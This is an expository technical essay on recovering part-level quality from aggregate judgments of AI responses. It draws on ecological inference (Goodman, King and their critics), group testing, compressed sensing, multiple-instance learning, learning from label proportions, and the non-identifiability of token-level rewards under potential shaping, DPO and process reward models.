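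The analyst needs variation in hedging that is unrelated to how likely the sentences are to be wrong. Some of this variation might come from users who ask for a cautious tone regardless of the question. Changes in subject matter would not help, because they usually alter both the hedging and the errors.

An important covariate may also be missing from the data. McCartan and Kuriwaki adapted a sensitivity analysis that calculates how far off an estimate could be if an unmeasured factor were related to composition and outcome with a given strength. The analyst can compare that strength with that of the measured covariates. In the Wallace data, omitting each county's state could have shifted the estimated racial gap by nearly 100 points. An analyst of responses could similarly check how far an estimate might shift if question difficulty were missing, but this wouldn't show whether some other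 factor exists.

### The dispute over King's method

The political scientist Gary King's 1997 book, *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, combines the regression with the bounds. For each voting precinct, the accounting identity allows many pairs of rates for the two groups. These pairs form a line on a graph with one rate on each axis. King assumes that the true pairs for all precincts come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no rate falls below 0 or above 1. His method finds the distribution that best fits all the lines together, then uses it to estimate which part of each precinct's line most likely contains the true pair.

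The method never gives an impossible rate, and it provides an estimate with a margin of uncertainty for each precinct and for the whole district. However, Kuriwaki and McCartan show that the basic model still relies on the constancy assumption, because the distribution is the same whatever the mix of groups. The lines for the three hedging responses all cross near the point where hedged sentences have an error rate of 63% and unhedged ones 3%. A method that looks for a common center will place its estimates near that point, but the true pairs are at the far ends of the lines.

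King showed that this could happen with a constructed example, which kept the true rates of 75 artificial precincts but rearranged their group shares so that the rates rose with the shares. The model's estimates then missed most of the true values. King wrote that no method could distinguish such data from harmless data without outside knowledge. King also claimed, more optimistically, that the method usually gives accurate answers even when constancy fails, and that its diagnostic checks help researchers avoid most of the remaining problems.

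King tested these claims on data for which the truth was known. By King's count, earlier work on ecological inference contained only 49 comparisons of an estimate with the truth, and *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* added more than 16,000. In 3,262 Louisiana precincts, King estimated Black turnout from totals alone and compared the results with official turnout records by race. Nearly all the estimates were close, except some in precincts with very few Black voters. Shalizi, reviewing the book, found the tests reassuring and noted that about 80% of the true values fell within the method's 80% ranges. However, the comparisons came from only a few datasets, and precincts in one state may all satisfy or violate the assumption together.

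The statistician David Freedman and three co-authors were much more critical in a 1998 review, reprinted as *On "Solutions" to the Ecological Inference Problem* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 2009). In their test data, King's estimates were far from the truth and similar to those of ordinary regression, and the diagnostics were unreliable. A simpler "neighborhood model" was more accurate. It assumes that different groups in the same precinct behave alike, so it gives everyone the precinct's average and then calculates each group's average across precincts.

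For responses, the neighborhood model would give every sentence its response's error rate. In the first hedging example, this produces 17% for hedged sentences and 15% for unhedged ones. These figures are closer to the truth than the regression's 63% and 3%, but they still wrongly make hedged sentences look worse. Ansolabehere and Rivers prove that this model always gives a gap in the same direction as the regression and never a larger one, so it cannot correct a gap that points the wrong way. In their illiteracy data, both methods wrongly made the foreign-born look more literate than other people.

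King (1999) replied in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* that the reviewers had misunderstood the method and their own results, and had refused to share their data and software when King and the journal's editor asked. The reviewers responded in *Rejoinder to King* (reprinted as Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 2009) that the objections had little substance. They wrote that the method works when its assumptions hold, but that its diagnostics do not show when they hold. Both sides accepted that no method can work on every dataset. They disagreed about whether a researcher who has only the totals can recognize a failure, which someone with a file of scored responses would need to do.

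### Tests with known answers in 2026

Kuriwaki and McCartan tested the methods on North Carolina's public voter file, which lists the race and party registration of about 5.1 million people. They added up the records by precinct, ran the methods on only the totals for 2,465 precincts, and compared the estimates with the individual records. The table shows the percentage registered as Democrats.

| Method | White voters | Black voters | Gap in points |
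|---|---|---|---|
| True figure | 19.5 | 73.8 | 54.3 |
| Goodman's regression | 17.5 | 84.8 | 67.3 |
| King's basic model | 13.8 | 85.8 | 72.0 |
| A later model based on counts | 17.8 | 83.3 | 65.5 |
| Flexible regression with covariates | 17.6 | 84.2 | 66.6 |

Every method got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size by at least 11 points. Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more likely to be Democrats than Black voters in mixed precincts. Heavily Black precincts strongly influence the slope of the line, so the methods overestimated the share of Democrats among Black voters elsewhere.

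The last method in the table, regression with covariates, adjusted for education, age, income, population density and distance to a city or university. For the Black-white gap, this improved on Goodman's regression by less than one point. It helped more with Hispanic voters, who make up only 5% of the file and no more than 27% of any precinct. Their true Democratic share was 33%. Goodman's regression gave 8%, King's model gave 86%, and the regression with covariates gave 29%. The standard error from King's model was about one point, but its estimate was off by 53 points, which supports the complaint that its uncertainty estimates can be unreliable. However, this was the basic model without covariates, and King regards the diagnostics and extensions as part of the method.

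The second test concerned ticket-splitting, or voting for one party's candidate for president and the other's for Congress. Kuriwaki and McCartan had anonymous records of individual ballots from 63 congressional districts in 2020, and 5.2% of major-party presidential voters in those records had split their ticket. Most of the methods' estimates were too low. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican congressman, but Goodman's regression estimated that 9% of Biden's voters and 102% of Donald Trump's voters had done so.

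The reason was again that people in one-sided places behaved differently. Biden and Trump voters each split their tickets least in precincts where nearly everyone voted for their candidate, and those precincts have the most influence on the line. Adding covariates helped only modestly, partly because ticket-splitting depended on the mix of voters itself. Controlling for the mix would remove the variation that the method needs.

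Responses made up almost entirely of one kind of text could also distort the regression's estimate. A response that is nearly all citations may be a reading list, in which the model invents sources more often than when it cites one in passing. In a simulation by Kuriwaki and McCartan, adding one unusual precinct to 20 ordinary ones threw the regression's estimate off by more than 40 points, while the true average moved by about two. An analyst should therefore read the responses most dominated by one kind of text before trusting the regression line.

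These tests also involved true counts, which are the easiest case for such methods. Shalizi noted that King's approach assumes the whole is the sum of its parts, which works for counting people but is far from true in general. A star rating for a whole response may not be the sum of its parts, and researchers who regress human preferences on features face the same problem.

### Judging paragraphs, responses or conversations

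The size of the unit also matters, as it did with Robinson's states and regions. A developer makes a similar choice when deciding whether raters will judge paragraphs, responses or whole conversations.

The four responses to easy and hard questions could instead come from two conversations, one containing both easy questions and the other both hard ones, with a grader who reports only each conversation's overall error rate. The easy conversation would have a hedged share of 0.2 and an error rate of 0.08, and the hard one would have 0.4 and 0.18. Estimates based on these two conversations would differ from those based on the four separate responses, even though the sentences are the same.

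| What the grader scores | Estimated error rate, hedged | Estimated error rate, unhedged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 48% | −2% |
| Responses | 23.5% | 8.5% |
| Single sentences | 0% | 18.6% |

Scoring whole conversations makes the mistake worse because each conversation groups questions of similar difficulty. The analyst can no longer compare responses to equally hard questions, where more hedging goes with fewer errors, but can still compare easy questions with hard ones, where more hedging goes with more errors. If both conversations had instead contained one easy and one hard question and the same total amount of hedging, each would have had a hedged share of 0.3. Their error rates would have been 0.12 and 0.14, but the analyst could not have estimated a slope because the hedged share would have been the same in both.

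King explains that the accuracy of the estimates depends on how borders group people. If borders separate the groups completely, the totals give each group's rate exactly. If borders group people at random, the regression is right on average but imprecise, and larger units make it less precise. The regression is biased when the borders make a group's share correlate with other influences on the outcome, as conversations about a single hard subject do.

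According to King, smaller units usually carry less risk of bias, and in the extreme case of one person per unit, aggregation hides nothing. Paragraph scores would therefore help most if some paragraphs were all hedges and others had none. If the hedges were spread evenly through a response, every paragraph would have the same mix, and scoring paragraphs separately would do little to distinguish hedges from other sentences.

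Comparing two sizes of unit also helps check whether error rates are constant. If each kind of sentence had the same average error rate everywhere, the lines for responses and conversations would agree apart from chance. In the example, they differ by more than 24 points for hedged sentences, so the same pattern in a large dataset would show that the average rates vary. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they are constant, since both lines could be wrong in the same way.

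Using smaller units can distort scores for text, though not counts of votes. A grader who sees only one paragraph may miss that it contradicts an earlier one, or may reject a correct step because the definition it uses is on the previous page. If the grader reads the whole response first, an error elsewhere may affect the score for a paragraph that is fine. The paragraph scores are then no longer simple counts of the errors inside each paragraph, so the accounting identity that justifies the line fails.

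## When can pooled judgments still single out a bad part?

Regression is limited to the responses that already exist. A tester who can choose which sentences a judge sees together can learn much more from each verdict. If one of 1,000 sentences is bad, ten verdicts can be enough to find it, but only under strict assumptions about the judge and the sentences.

### Group testing

In 1943, when the US Army had to screen large numbers of recruits for syphilis, Robert Dorfman pointed out that a laboratory could mix blood from many men and test the mixture. A negative result would clear all of them, and a positive result would mean that at least one had the disease. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) surveys the mathematics that grew out of this idea. In the standard model, a pool of items fails the test exactly when it contains a bad item, and the tester decides which items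 go into each pool.

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 sentences is bad. The tester shows the judge 500 of them. If the judge fails this pool, the bad sentence is in it, and if the judge passes it, the bad sentence is among the other 500. The next test splits the 500 suspects in half again. The number of suspects falls to 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1, which takes ten tests.

No method can guarantee the answer in fewer. Each verdict is a pass or a fail, so T tests can produce at most 2^T different patterns of results, and every possible set of bad items needs its own pattern. If k of n items are bad, this gives

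T ≥ log₂ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 1,000 sentences, the minimum is 10 tests if one is bad, 19 if two are, 78 if ten are and 465 if a hundred are. A tester who chooses each pool after seeing the earlier verdicts can get close to this minimum. The tester divides the items into k groups and searches each by halving, which takes k·log₂(n/k) tests plus at most a fixed multiple of k.

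Group testing stops saving tests when bad items are common. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that once bad items make up 36.9% of the total, no method guaranteed to be right can use fewer tests than checking the items one by one. Group testing can therefore help find a rare mistake in a good response, but not sort through a response that is wrong throughout.

Raters also make mistakes, and a single wrong verdict sends the halving search into the wrong half. A rater may overlook one false sentence in a pool of 500, just as a pooled blood test can miss an infected sample diluted by a large volume of healthy blood.

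Someone working with responses that raters have already judged cannot choose how the sentences are pooled. Methods exist for pools that are fixed in advance, and the simplest is to clear every item that appears in a pool that passed and treat the rest as suspect. This works if each item appears in several pools. But most sentences appear in only one response, so when a response fails, all of its sentences remain suspect.

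### When the flaws add up

A numerical score can provide more information than a pass-or-fail judgment. Suppose each flaw lowers a response's score by some number of points and the deductions add up. If the whole response loses 8 points and a pool with half of its sentences loses 3, the tester knows that this half contains flaws worth 3 points and the other half contains flaws worth 5. A pass-or-fail judgment of the same pool would have shown only that the first half contains a flaw.

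Each score gives one equation, so finding N unknown costs would normally take N scores. Far fewer are enough if nearly all the costs are zero. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, showed that a standard optimization method can then recover the costs from a small number of random measurements. The method looks for the list of costs that fits the scores and has the smallest total size. This field is known as compressed sensing. As *Remote sensing via ℓ1 minimization* (2012) states the main result, if s of the N costs are not zero, the number of measurements m must be at least

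m ≥ C · s · log(N/s)

where C is a constant. With 10 flaws among 1,000 sentences, s·log(N/s) is about 46. The requirement grows with the number of flaws and only slowly with the length of the text, much as in group testing.

In this result, every measurement mixes all the items with random weights, whereas a pool of sentences either contains a given sentence or doesn't. *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements* (2016) covers pools like these. If no sentence raises a pool's score, a least-squares fit restricted to nonnegative values can find how much each sentence lowers it.

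Whether pooled judgments can single out a bad part depends largely on how the pools are formed. Candès and Plan (2010), in *A Probabilistic and RIPless Theory of Compressed Sensing*, require independent random measurements with a property called isotropy. For pools of sentences, this roughly means that including one sentence must not make another more or less likely to be included. An experimenter can arrange this by flipping a coin for each sentence. *ContextCite* (2024) uses this kind of randomization to find which sources in a prompt a language model relied on for a statement. It drops each source with probability 1/2, records how the model responds, and fits a linear model in which most sources have no effect. In its tests, 32 such prompts were enough even when there were many sources. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*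 (2026) describes a similar procedure that deletes sentences from a prompt and joins the rest, with up to 1,000 versions of each prompt.

When a model writes responses in the ordinary way, some sentences tend to appear together, such as a conclusion and the argument for it, or a caveat and the claim it qualifies. If two sentences always appear together, scores for whole responses can't show how much each one lowered the scores, no matter how many responses are scored.

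### When one bad item spoils the bag

Multiple-instance learning, a type of machine learning, offers a way around the problem that sentences rarely recur. The learner looks for a rule that predicts from a sentence's content whether it is bad, so only similar sentences have to recur. Each pool is called a bag, and a bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive. The learner sees only the bags' labels. The method began with drug design, where a molecule can take many shapes and binds to its target if any of them fits, but the experiment doesn't show which shape did. In our case, the bag is a response, and it counts as bad if any of its parts is bad.

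*Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) describes a 1998 theorem by Blum and Kalai that gives conditions under which this is possible. The theorem applies when all items are independent draws from the same source. In that case, if an efficient algorithm can learn a type of rule from single items despite random label errors that all go in the same direction, an efficient algorithm can also learn that type of rule from bags.

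Suppose each response has 20 sentences, each sentence independently has a 5% chance of being bad, and a response is judged bad if any of its sentences is. The learner picks one sentence at random from each response and gives it the response's label. A bad sentence is always labeled bad, while a good one is labeled bad only if at least one of the other 19 is bad, which happens 62% of the time. The labels are often wrong, but they still mark bad sentences as bad more often than good ones, so with enough data the learner can find out what the bad sentences have in common. The difference shrinks as responses get longer. With 100 sentences per response, good sentences would be labeled bad more than 99% of the time.

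If the items in a bag depend on each other, the guarantee no longer holds. Sabato and Tishby give an example in which every bag contains one positive and one negative item, so all the bags are positive and the data don't show which items are responsible. Computation can also be an obstacle. They cite a proof by Auer and colleagues about rules under which an item is positive if each of its measurements lies within a certain range. No algorithm can learn such rules from arbitrary bags in a manageable time as both the bags and the number of measurements grow, unless a widely held belief in computer science is false.

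Sabato and Tishby also show that, even when the items in a bag are dependent, the number of training bags needed to predict the labels of new bags grows only with the logarithm of the bag size. They point out that this doesn't yield a good rule for single items.

A rule can judge every response correctly and still be useless for finding the bad parts. Suppose a model hedges once in every response that contains a false claim, and never in other responses. A detector that flags hedges would judge every response correctly without finding one false claim. If each failed response has 20 sentences, including one hedge and one false claim, the detector would also classify 18 of the 20 correctly, missing the false claim and wrongly flagging the hedge.

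A detector can also do well on items but badly on bags. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, gives the example of a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the items in every negative bag, which makes it right about 99% of those items but wrong about every one of those bags. Mistakes in positive bags are easier to miss. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) explains that a detector that overlooks a bad item still gets the bag right if it flags any other item, even a good one. A developer who chooses the detector that best predicts verdicts on responses may therefore reject one that is better at finding bad sentences.

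### When the grader reports a proportion

If the grader reports the share of wrong claims in each response, the task is called learning from label proportions. It uses the same data as Goodman's regression, but the goal is a rule that classifies individual claims. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (Yu, Choromanski and colleagues, 2014) explains in two steps when this can work.

The first step concerns the proportions. Suppose the bags are independent of each other, though the items inside a bag need not be. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rule's average error in predicting the proportions of new bags is at most ε higher than on the training bags, if the number of training bags m satisfies

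m ≥ (64/ε²) · (2V·ln(12r/ε) + ln(4/δ))

Here r is the number of items in a bag, and V measures how flexible the type of rule is. Because r appears only inside a logarithm, increasing it from 20 to 2,000 raises the required number of bags by only about 60% when ε is 0.1.

The second step, from proportions to single items, requires bags in which almost all items have the same label. If at most a share η of a bag's items differ from the rest, and the rule predicts the bag's proportion to within ε, then the rule classifies at least a share 1 − 2η − ε of the items correctly. The factor of 2 is needed because the rule can miss all the unusual items and flag equally many ordinary ones. For bags that are half positive and half negative, the bound guarantees nothing, because a rule that gets every item wrong would still predict 50% for each bag.

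Even with nearly pure bags, the guarantee can be of little use if errors are rare. Suppose 5% of the claims in every response are wrong and a rule predicts this proportion exactly. The theorem then guarantees that the rule classifies at least 90% of the claims correctly. But a rule that flagged only correct claims, 5% of each response, would achieve that without finding any errors, and a rule that labeled every claim correct would achieve 95%. The data are much more useful if some responses are almost entirely wrong and others almost entirely right. *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (2024) supports this for one common training method, showing that an upper bound on the estimation error is lowest when each bag groups items with similar expected labels.

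Pooled judgments can also show that one kind of claim is wrong more often than others if the claims are grouped at random. Suppose 10% of all claims are wrong, but 30% of numerical ones are, and someone shuffles the claims into bags of 20. If a bag contains a particular numerical claim, the other 19 claims are a random sample, so the bag's expected error rate is (0.3 + 19 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.11, which is 0.01 above the overall rate. Multiplying that difference by 20 and adding the overall rate gives 0.3, the error rate for numerical claims.

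*Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a method that gives an unbiased estimate of how well a rule classifies single items. However, each bag counts as roughly one label, so a million claims in random bags of 20 are about as useful for learning as 50,000 individually labeled claims. Earlier results cited in the paper show that, in general, no method can do fundamentally better.

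The calculation goes badly wrong if the bags aren't random. Suppose numerical claims tend to appear in answers to harder questions, where the other claims have an error rate of 12% instead of 10%. The expected error rate of the bag is then (0.3 + 19 × 0.12) / 20 = 0.129. The same correction now gives 0.1 + 20 × 0.029 = 0.68, so a two-point difference in the other claims' error rate makes the estimate for numerical claims 68% instead of the true 30%.

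### Comparing losses on bags and on items

Developers can train a rule on bag scores in two ways. A bag-level loss compares the bag's score with the average of the rule's predictions for its items. An item-level loss compares each prediction with the bag's score, as if that were the item's own score. Developers of outcome reward models take much the same item-level approach when they copy a response's label onto every token.

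Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning from Aggregate responses* that, for squared errors, the item-level loss equals the bag-level loss plus a penalty for giving different predictions to items in the same bag. The penalty makes the estimates more stable but also pulls them toward treating all the items alike. For linear rules and random bags of k items, their formulas imply that, with very large datasets, the item-level loss shrinks every effect to 1/k of its true size. In the shuffled-claims example, numerical claims would seem only 1 point worse than average instead of 20.

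The item-level loss can still be more accurate when data are scarce and noisy. With five items per bag and ten items per characteristic in the model, the formulas predict that it is more accurate if the noise variance is more than about two thirds of the variance that the characteristics explain. With less noise, the bag-level loss is more accurate.

Even with a good loss, finding a rule may be infeasible. Guruswami and Saket (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Boolean Functions from Label Proportions*, consider rules such as "a claim is wrong if it has at least one of these warning signs". Such a rule is easy to learn when each claim is labeled, because the learner can cross out every sign that appears in a correct claim. When claims are grouped into bags of at most two and only the proportion of wrong claims in each bag is known, finding a rule of this form that fits even 1% of the bags is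 NP-hard, even if a perfect one exists, so no fast algorithm can succeed on every dataset unless P = NP.

Boosting, a standard method that combines several mediocre rules, may not help either. In *Weak to Strong Learning from Aggregate Labels*, Makhija and Saket (2024) constructed pairs of items for which there is always a rule that fits 90% of the pairs, however they are weighted, but no rule that fits noticeably more. Both results use datasets built to be difficult, so they rule out a general guarantee but don't show that typical responses are this hard.

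### Which assumptions hold for text?

A list of references comes close to the ideal case, closer than most text, because each entry exists or doesn't regardless of the others, and removing one leaves the rest unchanged. If a judge reliably fails any list that contains an invented reference, a tester can find the reference by repeatedly splitting the list in half and having the judge assess each half.

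Responses are not random bags. In *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that methods designed for random bags do worse when the bags group similar items. Their method allows such grouping, but it assumes that an item's label depends only on that item and that the labels in a bag are otherwise independent. The sentence "It doubled the following year" breaks the first assumption, because its truth depends on what "it" refers to. Each item could be defined to include the whole response, but a rule could then predict the score from the rest of the response and mark any sentence as the bad one.

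Sometimes there is no bad part to find. Suppose a model writes a short story, and the judge fails any version that contradicts itself.

| Sentences in the version | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither of the two below | Pass |
| "Anna was an only child." | Pass |
| "Anna's brother met her at the station." | Pass |
| Both | Fail |

Either sentence would be fine without the other. The flaw belongs to the pair, and deleting either sentence removes it.

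A halving search would still single out one sentence. Suppose the story has eight sentences and the contradiction is between the second and the seventh. The tester submits sentences 1 to 4, which pass, and concludes that the bad sentence is among the last four. Sentences 5 and 6 pass together, and then sentence 7 passes on its own. By elimination, the tester blames sentence 8, which plays no part in the contradiction. If the tester had tested the later half first at each step, they would have blamed sentence 1. Two more tests would reveal the mistake, because sentence 8 passes alone and the story still fails without it.

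An additive model would at least find the right pair. If a contradiction lowers the score by one point and the tester includes each sentence with probability 1/2, the best linear fit subtracts half a point for each of the two contradictory sentences. But this wrongly implies that each does harm by itself. Aldridge and colleagues describe complex group testing, in which a pool fails if it contains certain combinations of items. This model fits the contradiction, but the tester then has to search among pairs, and even 20 sentences form 190 pairs.

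Deleting text can also create a flaw. Suppose a response says: "The first train leaves at 6:10. On Sundays, there is no train before 8:05." The full response is accurate, but without the second sentence it would mislead anyone traveling on a Sunday, so a careful judge would fail it. Under the rules of group testing, the first sentence must then be bad, and every pool that contains it should fail, yet the full response passes. Group testing also has a model for this, in which items called inhibitors make a pool pass even though it contains a bad item. Applying that model here would mean calling the first sentence bad, although it is misleading only when the second is missing.

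## Can token rewards be recovered from response scores?

In the story about Anna, neither of the contradictory sentences was bad on its own, so searching for a single bad sentence could not work. Token rewards avoid this problem because each is a number that depends on the token, the prompt and the earlier tokens. The token rewards in a response add up to the response's score. The words "Anna's brother" can have a reward of 0 in most stories and −1 in a story that has already called Anna an only child.

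The same verdicts would also fit if calling Anna an only child had a reward of −1 and every continuation that leaves out her brother had a reward of +1. Even unlimited response-level feedback fits infinitely many sets of token rewards, so any method that reports a single set must use something besides the feedback.

### Two tokens and one point

Suppose a language has only two tokens, a and b, and every response is two tokens long. A judge gives "aa" a score of 1 and the other three responses a score of 0. The following values for the six token rewards fit all four scores.

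| Token | What comes before it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | Nothing | c |
| b | Nothing | d |
| a | a | 1 − c |
| b | a | −c |
| a | b | −d |
| b | b | −d |

Here c and d can be any numbers. If c is 0, the rewards for the first and second a in "aa" are 0 and 1. If c is 1, they are 1 and 0, and if c is 100, they are 100 and −99. The total for "aa" is always 1, and the total for "ab" is always c − c = 0.

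The scores do determine one difference between token rewards. If the first token is a, a second a earns exactly 1 point more than b, because (1 − c) − (−c) = 1. Both of these second tokens end the response, so no later reward can offset a change in theirs. Later rewards can offset a change in the first token's reward, so the difference between c and d can be anything.

### One free number for each prefix

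The general result follows from the tree structure of possible responses. A prefix is the beginning of a response, and the tree branches at every token because each possible next token makes a different, longer prefix. Since a prefix contains all its earlier tokens, there is only one way to reach it, so the branches never rejoin.

Take two sets of token rewards, r and r′, that give every complete response the same total. For any prefix s, add up the rewards of its tokens under each set, and let Φ(s) be the total under r′ minus the total under r. When the next token t extends the prefix to s+t, this gap grows by r′(s, t) − r(s, t). Rearranging gives

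r′(s, t) = r(s, t) + Φ(s+t) − Φ(s)

Φ is 0 for the empty prefix, which has no tokens to add up, and 0 for every complete response, because the totals agree. Conversely, if we start with r and choose any values of Φ for the prefixes in between, the equation gives an r′ with the same total as r for every response. This is because each of these values along a response is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel.

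The sets of token rewards that fit the scores therefore differ by exactly one free number for each unfinished, non-empty prefix. Changing rewards in this way is called potential shaping, where Φ is the potential, and it moves reward between earlier and later tokens without changing any response's total. In the two-token language, these prefixes are "a" and "b", and their free numbers are c and d.

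The count of these free numbers grows quickly with response length. With a vocabulary of two tokens and responses of length ten, there are 1,024 possible responses and 2,046 token rewards, which leaves 1,022 free numbers. Other sequential problems can have fewer. Every prefix of a text needs its own free number, but in chess, different orders of moves can lead to the same position and share one.

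A response with n tokens has n − 1 unfinished prefixes, so its first n − 1 tokens can have any rewards, as long as the last token's reward brings the sum to the response's score. For example, the response about biscuits failed its check and scored 0. Its four sentences could have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0 or of −5, 2, 2 and 1, and both sets fit the verdicts on every possible response.

The proof assumes nothing about how the judge reaches a score. If a token's reward may depend on all the text before it, any scores can be written as sums of token rewards, because the last token can be assigned the whole score and the others zero. Saying that the score is the sum of the token rewards is therefore a bookkeeping convention that no data could contradict.

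### What comparisons leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data of various kinds reveal about rewards in any sequential decision problem. For text, leaving aside sequences that can never occur, three of their results come to this:

| Data | What remains free |
|---|---|
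| The exact score of every complete response | One number per unfinished, non-empty prefix |
| Preferences between complete responses | The same numbers, plus a constant |
| Preferences between fragments of any length | Nothing |

The constant appears because a preference depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the rewards of both possible first tokens raises all four scores by 5 and changes no preference. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between sequences with different starting points, so they need only one constant for the whole problem. Judges of language models normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the training method of that name, therefore treats reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

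Preferences reveal the size of the gap between two responses' scores only if judges sometimes pick the lower-scoring one, at a rate that depends on the gap in a known way. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for example, a judge who picks one response over another 88% of the time must score it about 2 points higher. If the judge always picked the better response, the choices would show only the order, and the better response could be ahead by 1 point or by 1,000.

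If a judge could compare the fragment "a" with an empty fragment, as in the last row of the table, the choices would reveal c directly, provided that judges add up the rewards inside each fragment. There is evidence that people don't do this.

### Do people add up rewards?

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two short clips of driving, one where a car speeds toward a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and one where a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The second car has lost more reward so far, but most people would probably prefer its driving. A half-finished proof heading for a dead end poses the same problem, because it contains no errors yet.

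Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. When each action has a predictable result,

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the segment + V(end))

where V is the most reward that could still be collected from a given point. The car heading for the wall has a high regret because V has collapsed by the end of the clip.

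To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Each move cost a small amount, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. Fifty participants who passed a comprehension check made 1,812 choices between pairs of short segments. On choices held back for testing, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person actually made. The regret model's advantage is modest, and it was measured in a game with known payoffs, not in text. The researchers also suspect that training or a different interface could lead people to judge by either regret or summed rewards.

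The two models make identical predictions when comparing two complete responses to the same prompt. Both responses have the same V(start), and V(end) is 0 because there is nothing left to write, so the response with the higher total always has the lower regret. Ordinary preference data therefore cannot show which model is right. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method for training language models on preferences can be derived from either model.

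The difference matters a great deal for fragments. In the two-token language, the highest reward still available after a first a is 1 − c, and the highest available from the start is 1. The regret of a first a is therefore 1 − (c + (1 − c)) = 0, whatever c is. The regret of a first b is always 1. If judges go by regret, even comparisons of single tokens give no information about c, because potential shaping leaves every regret unchanged.

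An analyst who wrongly assumes that such comparisons reflect summed rewards will still get numbers from them. A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), shows that these numbers approximate the optimal advantage, which is the negative of regret. The optimal advantage is itself a shaped version of the reward, with V as the potential, so the analyst would mistake one member of the family for the original reward.

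### Log-probability ratios

Direct preference optimization compares the model in training, π, with a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model before this stage of training. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, read a reward for each token from the two models' probabilities:

token reward = β · log( π(t | s) / π_ref(t | s) )

The reward is positive if training made the token more likely in that context and negative if training made it less likely. The developer chooses β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that if π is the best policy for some token rewards r under this penalty, the log-ratio equals

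r(s, t) + V(s+t) − V(s)

where V now also counts the penalty. This is potential shaping again, with V as the potential.

The method gives a single answer because π is a language model, so its next-token probabilities must add up to 1 after every unfinished prefix, including the empty one. This adds one condition per unfinished prefix, exactly as many as the values that preferences leave free. The conditions come from the way the method writes rewards, not from the judge.

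In the two-token language, suppose the reference model writes a second a with probability p after a first a. If we restore the constant for the prompt so that the rewards add up to the scores, the first a receives

c = β · log( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

With β = 1, c is 0.16 if p is 0.1, 0.62 if p is 0.5, and 0.93 if p is 0.9. The judge's scores are the same in all three cases. Two developers could therefore train different starting models on the same preferences, fit those preferences perfectly, and disagree about which a deserved the point.

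Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, use the same log-ratio as a process reward model that needs no labels for individual steps. They train it on whether the final answer is right, and their approach works with any training objective that writes a response's score as a log-ratio. Their central proposition gives the sum of the log-ratios up to token t a precise meaning:

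β · Σ log-ratios up to t = β · log E[ e^(R/β) ]

Here R is the log-ratio score of a complete response, and E is the average over completions that the reference model would write from that point. The right-hand side is an exponential average, which gives high scores more weight than an ordinary average does. A step's reward is the change in this average from the previous step.

The proposition follows from the fact that, for any complete response, e^(R/β) is its probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. When we average this ratio over the reference model's completions of a prefix, the reference model's probabilities for the completions cancel, and those of π add up to 1. This leaves the prefix's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. The equation therefore holds for any two language models that can produce the same texts, even if neither has learned any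 mathematics. We can use it to interpret the number, but it is no evidence that a step with a low number contains an error.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that the exponential average lies between the ordinary average of the final scores and their maximum. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. In the two-token language with p = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. They argue that the average tends to be too low and the maximum too high, so a value in between could be more accurate than either. This is plausible, but the bounds don't prove it, since a value between two wrong estimates can be further from the truth than one of them. The comparison also requires a true value, which exists for "the average final score if this model writes the rest", but response scores alone do not give c one.

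In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) take log-ratios from one trained model and use them as token rewards to vary β from token to token while training another. They report that the method is robust to variations in these rewards, so good results from it are weak evidence that the rewards were right.

### Other ways to divide the score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, run an ordinary reward model on every prefix and give each token the change in the score:

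reward of token t = R(prompt and tokens up to t) − R(prompt and tokens before t)

These changes add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone, because the scores in between cancel. In their example, the question is whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The usual method assigns the whole score of 0.8 to the end-of-response marker, while theirs assigns the largest share to the opening "Yes".

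The potential here is the reward model's output for unfinished text. The training data doesn't determine this output, because every label was for a complete response. Two reward models could agree on all complete responses and still score the unfinished text "a" differently. Li and colleagues treat the intermediate outputs as natural running evaluations. Yuan and colleagues are more cautious about using models trained on complete responses to score partial ones.

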